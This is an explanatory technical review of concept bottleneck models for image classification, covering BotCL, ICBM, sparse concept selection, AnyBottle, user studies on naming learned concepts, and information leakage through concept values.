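**Consistency within a concept.** For each concept, BotCL averages the image features, weighted by the attention map, to describe what the concept found. It then takes the images in which the concept's value is above average for the batch, the group of images in one training step. The loss is

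−(average cosine similarity between these descriptions, over all pairs of images).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers and 0 for two with nothing in common. A concept that marks a wing in one photograph and a branch in another has a higher loss than one that always marks wings.

**Distinctness between concepts.** BotCL combines each concept's descriptions across the batch and computes

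average cosine similarity between the combined descriptions, over all pairs of concepts.

Minimizing this makes two concepts less likely to detect the same thing. The TANGOS penalties in ProbChecklist have a similar purpose, but they compare the pixels that concepts depend on, whereas BotCL compares the features found there.

**Binary values.** The last term is the average over concepts and images of

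(|2t − 1| − 1)².

It is 1 for a soft concept of 0.5, 0.25 for 0.75, and 0.01 for 0.95, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

### What each term contributes

Wang and colleagues varied the weight of one term at a time. Without the contrastive term, accuracy fell considerably on bird photographs and artificial images of shapes. The term helped less on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, perhaps because it has more training images. The benefit surprised Wang and colleagues because the term uses the same class labels as the classification loss. It adds no information about the images, so it must help by making good concepts easier to find.

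Removing the consistency or distinctness term had almost no effect on accuracy, apart from a slight drop on the bird images. Very different sets of concepts can classify images equally well, so training for accuracy alone does little to make the concepts clear. Large weights on these two terms made training fail.

Accuracy fell as the weight on the push towards binary values increased. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information in the soft values, such as how much of the image a concept covers. A concept with full attention on one square has a value of 0.76, and one with full attention on two squares has a value of 0.96. Both count as "present", but they give the head different inputs. A weak push therefore preserves accuracy, but the list of present concepts no longer explains the whole prediction. A very strong push can stop training because the gradients become too small.

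### Accuracy on four datasets

Wang and colleagues used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues, with the same split into training and test images. They took the first 200 classes from ImageNet. They used 20 concepts for the handwritten digits, 15 for the artificial shapes and 50 for the photographs. All accuracies are percentages.

| Model | Birds | ImageNet, 200 classes | Digits | Shapes |
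|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |

SENN is an earlier model that learns concepts by reconstructing images, and ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned examples. The contrastive version of BotCL was the most accurate concept-based model on three of the four datasets, and far more accurate than a model using concepts from clustering a network's features. It even scored slightly higher than the standard network on both sets of photographs.

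Reconstruction worked only for the handwritten digits. They are centered, so a given kind of stroke nearly always appears in the same place. In photographs, the same object can be anywhere, and a value that records only how strongly a wing is present doesn't include the position the decoder needs to draw it. Reconstruction also did badly on the shapes, which appear in random positions.

On bird images, BotCL can also be roughly compared with Koh and colleagues' models, which use concepts that people labelled. Their best model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than their standard network, while BotCL was 0.9 points more accurate than its standard network. But Koh and colleagues' standard network was 9.4 points more accurate than BotCL's, so BotCL had a lower accuracy to match.

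### Tests with fewer concepts

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. They tested BotCL on seven tasks while developing a competing model, LCBM. They also used ResNet-18, but usually with far fewer concepts than Wang and colleagues. The last three columns are percentages.

| Task | Classes | M | Standard network | BotCL, contrastive | BotCL, reconstruction |
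|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 2 | 10 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| Sum of two digits | 19 | 10 | 73.5 | 44.8 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 15 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 20 | 59.5 | 33.7 | 7.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 6.6 |
| Skin lesions | 4 | 14 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Birds | 200 | 112 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 20.1 |

The contrastive version kept up with the standard network on the tasks with two and four classes but fell 24 to 26 points behind when it had to distinguish 100 or 200 classes using 20 or 30 concepts. A stronger pretrained network narrowed these gaps to 9 to 11 points, and the gap on the birds to 3 points.

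The result for birds is hard to reconcile with the 74.0% that Wang and colleagues reported with only 50 concepts. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy. BotCL's original procedure first trains the image network on the species labels, while LCBM leaves its pretrained network unchanged. If De Santis and colleagues also left the network unchanged when they tested BotCL, they put BotCL at a disadvantage.

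On the sums, the head isn't the obstacle. Suppose the ten concepts were "there is a 0" to "there is a 9", and the weight of each digit for each possible sum were

−(digit − sum ÷ 2)².

For a 2 and a 6, the score for a sum of 8 is −4 − 4 = −8, while the scores for 7 and 9 are both −8.5 and all the others are lower. The correct sum always has the highest score, even when the two digits are equal. So ten concepts and BotCL's head could solve the task perfectly if the extractor recognized every digit, but training did not reach this solution. ProbChecklist had the same difficulty with four digits and four concepts.

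LCBM reached 75.4% on the sums and 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet. But each of its concepts also passes on 128 extra numbers, which another network uses to compute the concept's weights for that image. Two images with identical ticks can therefore get different predictions. This means the ticks explain less about LCBM's predictions than one might assume from its accuracy.

### Changing the numbers of concepts and classes

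With 50 concepts, BotCL was about as accurate as a standard network on up to 200 ImageNet classes, but less accurate on more than that. In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed the number of classes and varied the number of concepts. Accuracy peaked at 100 concepts for the ten digits, 150 for 50 bird species, and 100 for 50 ImageNet classes. With 300 or more, training failed. According to the supplement, using more concepts tends to produce finer ones, so the best number also depends on how detailed an explanation should be. Users have to find it by trial and error, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

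BotCL doesn't necessarily use every concept it has. Of the 20 concepts for digits, 12 were not present in any image. The remaining eight were enough for an accuracy of about 98%.

### Shapes with known concepts

To check the learned concepts against a known answer, Wang and colleagues used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colors and positions. Five of the shapes determine 15 labels through rules such as "shape 2, 3 or 5 is present" and "shape 2 or shape 3 is present, but not both", while the other ten are distractions. The researchers trained BotCL on 18,000 images, giving it the labels but not the rules.

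A concept covers a shape if its attention extends over at least about 90% of the shape's square. Wang and colleagues matched each of the five shapes with a different concept so as to make total coverage as high as possible, then computed three scores:

- completeness, the average share of images in which the matched concept covers its shape;
- purity, the coverage of the matched shape divided by the concept's total coverage of all five shapes, averaged over the matched concepts;
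- distinctiveness, the average difference in coverage between pairs of matched concepts.

| M | Accuracy (%) | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 99.8 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Beyond 15 concepts, the scores barely changed. Even with 15, some concepts covered several shapes. Clustering produced purer concepts but much lower accuracy.

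The low purity may come from the task as much as from BotCL. For example, no weighted sum of the five shapes can represent "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". If each shape on its own raises the score enough for a "yes", the two together raise it even more, when the answer should be "no". The same problem affects six of the 15 labels. A concept for "shapes 2 and 3 are both present" solves it, because the linear head can give that concept a large negative weight. Five perfectly pure concepts would therefore not be enough, and a model with a linear head has to learn some combinations of shapes to predict these labels correctly.

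### Can people name the concepts?

Wang and colleagues then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to describe the concepts. They used eight digit concepts, excluding the 12 that were never present, and 20 bird concepts from a model trained on 50 species. Twenty people judged each digit concept, and 30 judged each bird concept.

For each concept, participants saw images that had high values for it, and the attention map highlighted a region in each image. They described what the regions had in common by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, or answered "None of them" if they saw no consistent pattern. For digits, they combined one of three positions with one of eight shapes, such as "upper" and "a horizontal line", and could give two such pairs. For birds, they chose terms for body part, color, texture, action and background.

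There were two comparisons. In one, Wang and colleagues chose terms from the vocabulary and highlighted the matching regions by hand. In the other, they highlighted regions at random. They used three measures:

- discovery, the share of answers other than "None of them";
- agreement, based on how often two participants chose the same terms for a concept;
- overlap, the mutual information between the answers for different concepts, which is lower if people describe them differently.

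| Images | Highlighted regions | Discovery (%) | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | by hand | 100.0 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Digits | BotCL | 82.5 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Digits | random | 12.2 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Birds | by hand | 94.9 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Birds | random | 21.2 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

People usually found a pattern in BotCL's concepts and rarely found one in random regions. Most participants described digit concept 8 as the lower end of a slanted vertical line. Most could not identify concept 5, whose highlighted regions were too faint to see. This can happen when weak attention adds up over many squares.

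The bird concepts came close to the hand-made ones on discovery and agreement, but that is a modest standard because people often disagreed about the hand-made ones too. Many answers for BotCL were "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching", which fit a large share of bird photographs. The overlap scores are weak evidence of whether the bird concepts are distinct, because even random regions scored only 0.06 worse than hand-made ones.

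The agreement scores are also uncertain. The supplement's formula multiplies agreement by a factor that is zero when nobody answers "None of them". Nobody gave that answer for the hand-made digit concepts, so their score should be 0, but it is reported as 0.84. The published formula can't have produced the results, so the ranking of the rows is more trustworthy than the numbers.

The study tested whether people could describe a concept's strongest examples with words the researchers had supplied, but not whether they could predict if a concept would be present in a new image. Users need to make that prediction to check an explanation.

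### Later user studies

Two studies from 2025 were less favorable. In *Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025) retrained BotCL with 20 concepts and compared it with a modified version, E-BotCL. Liangzhi Li, who had helped design BotCL, also worked on this study. Twenty participants judged each bird concept much as in the first study. They found a pattern in BotCL's concepts 39% of the time, compared with 87% in the first study, and agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.25.

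The discovery rate had a standard deviation of 45 points, close to the largest possible for an average of 39%. If this deviation measures variation between concepts, as in the first study, people recognized some concepts nearly every time and others almost never. This may be because three of the retrained model's concepts were never present, and another six were present in only two to four images each. So the first study's good result may not hold every time someone trains BotCL.

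E-BotCL processes two copies of each image's features, one with random parts missing, and is trained to detect the same concepts in both. All 20 of its concepts were in use, and participants found a pattern in every one. Agreement was 0.70. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.5% to 72.6% on the birds and from 76.8% to 77.0% on ImageNet. This is further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can understand the concepts.

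De Santis and colleagues gave 72 people 18 questions each, half about BotCL and half about LCBM. Participants had to spot the one image that did not belong to a concept, pick another image that did, and name the concept in one or two words of their own. Participants did better with LCBM on all three tasks, by up to 25 percentage points for spotting the image that did not belong and up to 64 for picking the one that did. The questions seem to have used whole images without highlighted regions, which would put BotCL at a disadvantage because a concept such as bird feet is hard to recognize when the feet aren't highlighted.

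They also compared concepts with human labels on five datasets, using the F1 score for the best one-to-one match. BotCL's contrastive version scored between 0.37 and 0.47, and LCBM between 0.55 and 0.88. In the digit tasks, the labels were the digits themselves, so a concept for a stroke that several digits share would score badly even if everyone could name it. The scores therefore measure how well the learned concepts match one particular set of concepts, not how clear they are in general.

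### Models that build on BotCL

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) applies BotCL's way of finding concepts to medical images such as skin photographs, blood smears and chest x-rays. It looks for 12 concepts in each of a network's 12 layers, 144 in total, while BotCL looks only in the final feature map of its image network. DDxBasis also records how the features vary within a concept's region, to preserve textures such as the border of a mole. Its weights can't be negative, so a concept that is present can only add to a diagnosis's score.

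On all five medical tasks, DDxBasis was more accurate than every other model Huang and colleagues tested that left the pretrained network unchanged. Its average accuracy was 12 points higher than that of a linear layer placed directly on the network's last layer. But they consider more than a hundred overlapping concepts too many for a doctor to weigh, so they sort the concepts into a few scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. This sorting does not change the prediction.

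*AnyBottle* (2026) addresses how to choose the number of concepts. It starts from a large pool of concepts found without labels, selects those that help reproduce a trained model's predictions, and adjusts how many it uses for each image. It matched or exceeded the trained model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no concept labels. It still uses a linear head, though the paper suggests replacing it with one based on logical rules.

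## Binary concept layers that are named after training

BotCL lost accuracy when Wang and colleagues pushed its concept values harder towards 0 and 1, but a model from May 2026 whose values are exactly 0 or 1 loses almost none. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it an implicit concept bottleneck model (ICBM) in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*. They start with an ordinary image classifier, in which a feature extractor turns a photograph into several hundred numbers and a linear layer turns those into class scores. They change only the extractor's last step, which now sets each number to 1 if its value before that step is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. Training uses only the class labels, and the concepts are "implicit" because they have no names until training is finished.

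Park and colleagues set three requirements for these concepts:

- binarity: a concept is either present or absent;
- class specificity: a concept is on for nearly all images of a class or for nearly none;
- completeness: predictions from the concepts alone are about as accurate as those of an ordinary network.

Class specificity makes concepts easier to name, but "the beak is visible" fails this requirement because it varies between photographs of the same species. If every concept were perfectly class-specific, all photographs of a species would get the same ticks. The ticks would then show how one species differs from another, but not what is visible in a particular photograph.

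ICBM comes fairly close to this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most concepts were on for nearly all images of deer or for nearly none. Using only an image's class, Park and colleagues correctly predicted each concept's value 96.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Training through a hard step

Small changes to a score rarely change the true-or-false output of a hard step. The step's gradient is zero at every score except 0, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Training passes gradients backwards through the network, so the layers before the step would never change.

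There are two common ways to train a network that uses a hard step. The straight-through estimator makes predictions with the hard step but adjusts the network using the gradient of a smooth curve, so the gradient belongs to a function that the model does not compute. The other way is to train with a steep sigmoid and replace it with the hard step afterwards. A steeper sigmoid is closer to the step, but it also flattens out sooner, so training stops adjusting concepts with large positive or negative scores.

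Park and colleagues put one curve inside another:

value = sigmoid(b × tanh(a × score)).

The slope at a score of zero is a × b ÷ 4. Far from zero, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−2a × |score|). A plain sigmoid with the same slope at zero is sigmoid(a × b × score), and its gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−a × b × |score|), which is faster when b is greater than 2. The table compares the two for a = 1.5 and b = 5, the values Park and colleagues used as an illustration.

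| Score | Gradient, composite function | Gradient, plain sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.0041 |
| 2 | 0.00050 | 0.0000023 |
| 3 | 0.000025 | 0.0000000013 |

A concept with a score that is on the wrong side of zero by 3 therefore gets a correction about 19,000 times as large as with the plain sigmoid. When training ends, the hard step replaces the composite function. This changes little, because about 98% of the values are already above 0.99 or below 0.01.

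The user has to choose a and b. Park and colleagues tried six pairs whose product is about 22, which keeps the curve close to the hard step except for scores very near zero. Their theory favors a small a and a large b, but this advice applies only to very large scores. At a score of 1, the gradient is about 0.00015 for a = 3 and b = 7.3, but only about 0.00000003 for a = 0.5 and b = 44, because a large b flattens the outer sigmoid. Extreme pairs also made training unstable in their experiments. The gradients still vanished when they used the function in every layer of a network with five hidden layers, but ICBM needs it in only one layer.

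### Accuracy with and without the binary layer

Park and colleagues tested three kinds of image network, each with its usual last layer and with binary concepts. ResNet and WideResNet are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All figures are percentages.

| Images | ResNet, usual | ResNet, binary | WideResNet, usual | WideResNet, binary | ViT, usual | ViT, binary |
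|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Birds, 200 species | 74.5 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.1 | 72.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 86.6 |

The binary version was more accurate in seven of the twelve comparisons and less accurate in four, by at most 0.3 percentage points. These are averages over five runs, and Park and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the small gains may be chance. The evidence is stronger that the binary version loses no meaningful accuracy.

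Training the network for binary values makes a large difference. When Park and colleagues split each feature of an already trained WideResNet at its median, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. The composite function matters less. A well-chosen steep sigmoid reached 95.7% and 78.7% after the switch to hard values, compared with 96.1% and 79.5% for the composite function. The straight-through estimator reached 94.3% and 74.8%.

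ICBM also has many concepts, one for each number in the network's last feature layer. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 and a standard ViT-Base has 768. Eight binary concepts could give each of 200 species its own combination of ticks, so the model has plenty of room to make up for the detail that binary values discard. Park and colleagues leave the question of how many concepts to use to future work. About half of the concepts were on for the deer. At that rate, a model with 512 concepts would give a reader about 250 ticks per image, each with its own weight for each class.

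### Naming a concept from two lists

Park and colleagues name a concept by listing the classes of images in which it is clearly on and the classes of images in which it is clearly off. They give both lists to GPT-5, a language model, and ask which attribute separates them. GPT-5 receives only the class names, not the images.

They illustrate this with Bewick's wren, a small brown bird, in the ViT model. The table shows the five concepts whose weights for that species are largest in absolute value. It also shows which ticks the photographs of the bird received when the model classified them correctly.

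| Concept | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 0 | Bewick's wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | lives on land | lives on or near water | 1 |
| 186 | hooked or spear-like bill | stout or conical bill | 1 |
| 690 | open grassland | dense shrubs | 0 |
| 153 | snatches food | extracts food | 0 |
| 217 | no yellow plumage | yellow plumage | 1 |

The names can make an error easier to understand. For one photograph that the model misclassified, the concept values were 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. According to their names, the three concepts marked 1 stood for a stout bill, open grassland and yellow plumage, and Park and colleagues say that the bird in the picture does look that way.

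Their other evidence that the names fit is weak. They show 20 photographs for concept 135 and point out that the name suits them. Several names describe habitat or feeding, which a photograph may not show, so the network must be responding to something else that correlates with them. GPT-5's longer answers also conflict. It describes concept 186 as separating bills that catch moving prey from bills that crack seeds or dig into wood, and concept 153 as separating bills that snatch exposed food from bills that break into hard food or probe crevices. These distinctions are nearly the same, yet the wren is on the first side of one and the second side of the other.

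The reasons given for the wren's ticks have similar problems. Concept 153 is about feeding, but the wren's 0 for it is supposedly due to the bird's preference for dense, brushy habitats, which is the subject of concept 690. One reason given for concept 217 is that the wren is not mainly black, but GPT-5 puts black birds in the same group as the wren.

A language model can probably find some difference between almost any two long lists of birds. Asking it to name random splits of the 200 species would show how convincing such names look when no real concept separates the groups. Park and colleagues report no such check, and they did not test whether anyone could use the names to predict which concepts would be ticked for a new photograph.

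### Switching concepts on and off for each image

One way to shorten an explanation is to keep a large set of concepts but use only a few for each image. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, did this with concepts that already had names. They used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, to score how well each phrase on a list fits an image. A separate on/off indicator then decides whether the score counts:

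class score = sum of (indicator × CLIP score × weight) over all concepts.

A linear layer and a sigmoid compute each indicator's probability of being on from CLIP's description of the whole image. During training, the model draws the indicators at random with these probabilities. A random draw has the same problem as a hard step, so Panousis and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Its standard form is

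sigmoid((log-odds of being on + ln(U ÷ (1 − U))) ÷ temperature),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the probability is 0.3, which gives log-odds of −0.85, and the temperature is 0.1. If U is 0.8, the result is 0.995, so the concept is almost fully on. If U is 0.5, the result is 0.0002. The concept comes out mostly on whenever U is above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time, as it should. But the result now changes smoothly with the probability, so training can adjust it.

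A penalty keeps most indicators off by comparing each indicator's probability of being on with a target of 0.0001. An indicator that is certain to be on adds about 9.2 to the penalty, which has a weight of 0.0001 in the loss. Turning on a concept for an image therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the classification loss by more than about 0.0009.

With CLIP's larger image network, the model was 79.3% accurate on ImageNet and used about 314 of its 4,505 concepts (7%) per image. On the bird dataset, it used about 28 of 211 (13%). Adding the indicators raised accuracy on four of five datasets, including from 75.1% to 79.5% on the bird dataset. This may be partly because the indicators add information of their own. They depend on the whole image description, so which ones are on can help identify a species even if that has little to do with the phrases.

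*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) compared the concepts whose indicators were on with the attributes that people had marked in each bird photograph. The score was the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The 2023 design scored 9.5%, and a new version that also examines parts of the image scored 17.6%. If each list had 30 attributes, 17.6% would mean that they shared nine. The new version also counts a concept as on if its probability is above 5%, although a concept with a probability near that threshold would have been off in most of the random draws during training.

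### Keeping only the strongest concepts

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, look for the concepts a trained network already uses. They approximate the network's internal activity on many image crops as sums of a limited number of shared patterns, with no negative amounts. Each pattern becomes a concept, and a new image's score for it is the cosine similarity between the pattern and the network's activity on that image.

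These scores are almost never exactly zero, so without selection every concept affects every prediction. The selector that worked best subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Suppose four concepts have scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05, and offsets of 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.02. The differences are 0.40, 0.05, 0.23 and 0.03. With k = 2, the selector keeps the first and third concepts and passes on 0.40 and 0.23.

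This selector needs no random draws or penalty because the user sets k directly. For each image, training adjusts the offsets and weights of only the concepts that the selector kept. Schrodi and colleagues also tried a selector that keeps every score above its offset. Because this involves a hard step, they trained the offsets with a straight-through estimator.

They compared these selectors with the indicators of Panousis and colleagues, using the same discovered concepts for both. "Active" is the average number of concepts that affect the score of at least one class.

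| Selection | ImageNet, active of 3,000 | Accuracy (%) | Birds, active of 200 | Accuracy (%) | Places, active of 1,825 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 79.8 | 200 | 75.2 | 1,825 | 52.4 |
| On/off indicator | 1,996 | 77.4 | 200 | 74.9 | 899 | 50.9 |
| k strongest | 42 | 79.3 | 64 | 75.0 | 162 | 51.2 |

Keeping the strongest concepts gave much shorter lists and slightly better accuracy than using the indicators. But the indicators left two thirds of the concepts on for ImageNet in this comparison, compared with 7% in the original experiments. The number they switch off evidently depends on the concepts and settings, so this comparison does not prove that learned indicators always produce long lists.

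On average, about five of the 42 concepts in a typical ImageNet prediction made up 95% of the total contribution to the predicted class. Each concept that the selector keeps still has a graded value, so it isn't simply marked true or false.

### How AnyBottle builds a short list

Both of these models keep hundreds or thousands of concepts in reserve. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, instead tries to find a small set that is enough for the whole task. Its pool of 8,192 concepts comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, each of which serves as a concept. A second network, the teacher, learns the task from the same image features without any concepts. AnyBottle then adds concepts one at a time:

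1. It fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. What remains is the residual.
2. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Concepts that are active in those regions become candidates, and a shortlist keeps up to 30 of them.
4. It adds the candidate that best matches the residual, then retrains the concept model.

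The score in the last step is the sum of (concept value × residual) over all images, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared concept values. Suppose four images have residuals of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for one class. A concept present only in the first two images scores 3 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.1. One present only in the first image scores 2, and one present in all four scores 0. The first concept has the highest score because it explains a pattern shared by two images.

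Selection normally stops when the concept model's accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's on validation data, or when adding concepts no longer helps. On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

A final round of training lets the model use fewer concepts on easy images. Each training step keeps only the first few concepts, in the order they were selected, and varies how many at random, so the model learns to predict from a list of any length. After training, the model can go through the concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence that one photograph showed a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% confidence for a polar bear.

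### What binary values cost

AnyBottle normally uses graded values, but its selection procedure also works with binary ones, so it is a useful test of how many more concepts a model needs when each can only be true or false. The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns show the difference in percentage points from the teacher's accuracy, with every class counted equally.

| Task | Graded concepts | Binary concepts | Accuracy gap, graded | Accuracy gap, binary |
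|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 34 | 90 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Dogs, 10 breeds | 37 | 89 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Machines, 15 types | 110 | 141 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Animals and machines, 20 types | 76 | 79 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Flowers, 102 species | 166 | 335 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 447 | 465 | −2.2 | −4.6 |

Models with graded values used fewer concepts on every dataset. The difference is clear for Imagenette, dogs and flowers, where the binary lists were at least twice as long. On the other three tasks, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but the binary models were also less accurate, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The binary model was more accurate only on the dogs, where it had 52 more concepts than the graded model.

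Binary lists tend to be longer because each concept can separate only two groups. One graded concept for the amount of yellow in a flower can sort flowers into three groups (none, some and a lot), but binary values need two concepts, such as "has some yellow" and "is mostly yellow". The longer list may still be easier to understand, since each item has a definite answer. However, AnyBottle measures a concept's consistency by how similar the image regions that activate it are, and by this measure binary concepts were more consistent on only two of the six tasks, and only slightly.

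These results are consistent with ICBM losing no accuracy, because ICBM starts with hundreds of concepts and never has to shorten the list. ICBM also trains the whole network to produce binary values, whereas AnyBottle takes its concepts from an autoencoder that learned to use graded ones. AnyBottle's results may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of binary values for concepts that were binary from the start. Applying AnyBottle's selection procedure to ICBM's concepts would help separate the effect of list length from the effect of training.

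### Testing names and enforcing them

A short list makes it practical to name each concept carefully. AnyBottle uses MAIA, a language model agent that runs experiments before naming a concept. MAIA looks at the images with the highest values for the concept, then generates or edits others to see how the value changes. If a concept seems to mean "dog", for example, MAIA can change the dog's color or remove the background. It has up to 25 rounds to reach a conclusion.

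The names are still sometimes wrong. MAIA named one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated the concept seem to show a chainsaw handle. A broader name, such as "mechanical handle", would have fitted better. Schrodi and colleagues had similar trouble when they used GPT-4o to name their concepts from image crops. Most names were good, but many were poor, especially for abstract concepts, and the researchers had to correct the poor ones by hand. Some concepts may not have a single correct name, since 12 of the 100 they inspected responded to several unrelated things.

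For text, *AnyBottle* includes the kind of test that ICBM lacks. A language model describes a concept in one sentence after reading the documents with the highest values for it. The same model then gets only that sentence and 20 other documents, and estimates how strongly the concept is present in each. These estimates had an average correlation with the real values of 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions are informative but leave much of the concepts' behavior unexplained.

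In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1 names each concept after comparing images in which it is active with images in which it isn't. The researchers treat this name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new detector on those labels so that it matches the name. The new concept may differ from the one that the original network used.

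## Whether a tick means what it seems to mean

The main objection to models with learned concepts is that they can predict well even when the concepts have little to do with their names or with the pictures people use to illustrate them.

### An arbitrary code for 200 birds

We can number the 200 species in the bird dataset alphabetically and write each number as eight binary digits. Species 178 becomes 10110010, because 178 = 128 + 32 + 16 + 2. If we treat each digit as a concept, the eight concepts have 2^8 = 256 possible patterns, enough for every species to have its own.

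A weighted head can decode these patterns. For each species, it gives a weight of 1 to the concepts that are true in the species' code and −1 to the others, then subtracts the number of ticks in the code. The score is 0 if the ticks match the code exactly, and it falls by 1 for every concept that differs. A photograph with the ticks 10110010 scores 0 for species 178, −1 for species 179 (10110011) and less than 0 for all the others.

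If the extractor can recognize the species, this model classifies every bird correctly. But its first concept means "number 128 or higher in the list", and its last means "odd number in the list". Someone who looked through the photographs that received a given tick would still see real beaks and wings, and might well find something that many of the photographs share.

Training is unlikely to arrive at exactly this code, but a loss based only on species labels doesn't rule it out. Even random concepts can carry a lot of information. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) starts with a network that describes each image with d numbers, from which a linear head can separate the classes. It proves that random graded concepts can very probably replace those numbers and keep the classes linearly separable, as long as the number of concepts grows in proportion to d.

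### Copies of the answer

A checklist can't use the bird code, because every tick has the same weight. More simply, every concept can copy the final answer. A positive example then gets M ticks and a negative one gets none, so any T from 1 to M gives perfect predictions. With M = 8, the explanation seems to list eight separate signs of disease, but it repeats one prediction eight times. This solution gives ProbChecklist the lowest possible loss.

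Limiting each extractor to one part of the input makes copying harder. An extractor that receives only heart rates can copy the answer only if heart rates determine it. But it can still learn to guess the answer as well as heart rates allow. Its tick may then mean "a heart rate like those of patients who died", so the same tick could stand for a sudden rise, a very low rate or a gap in the readings.

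The limit also has no effect on concepts that share a source. Without a penalty, ProbChecklist's concepts from the same image were nearly identical. In its tumour task, all six concepts come from the same abstract, so the counting rule would allow each of them to mean "this abstract is about a tumour".

### Leakage

Leakage is information about the answer that passes through a concept's value but is not part of the concept's apparent meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal version for concepts with human labels. There is task leakage if

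I(concept's value; answer) > I(true concept; answer),

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage between concepts has the same definition, with another concept in place of the answer.

A binary value can carry at most one bit of information, while a graded value can carry much more. Suppose a model gives "has a yellow head" a value of 0.901 for one species and 0.902 for another. A reader sees a yellow head in both cases, but the third decimal place distinguishes the two species.

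Leakage doesn't require such a deliberate code. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits. They then trained a network to estimate whether each remaining image showed a 4 or a 5. A second network received only these two estimates and had to tell odd digits from even ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though both concepts were false for every image and so useless for the task. The estimates depend on how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, so they also contain information about which other digit it is.

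Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a checklist rule with M = 3 and T = 2, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. If their true signs agree, they determine the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on the third number. The two true signs therefore allow an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUROC of at most 0.875, and a network trained on them reached both limits. The model with graded concepts had an accuracy above 90% and an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, so the values also contained some information about the missing item.

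Adding a third concept without labels did not solve the problem. The concept predicted the sign of the missing number with an average AUROC of 0.4, but the AUROC varied by about 0.4 between runs, so what the concept captured depended on chance. Every concept in a checklist of learned concepts is, like this third one, learned without labels.

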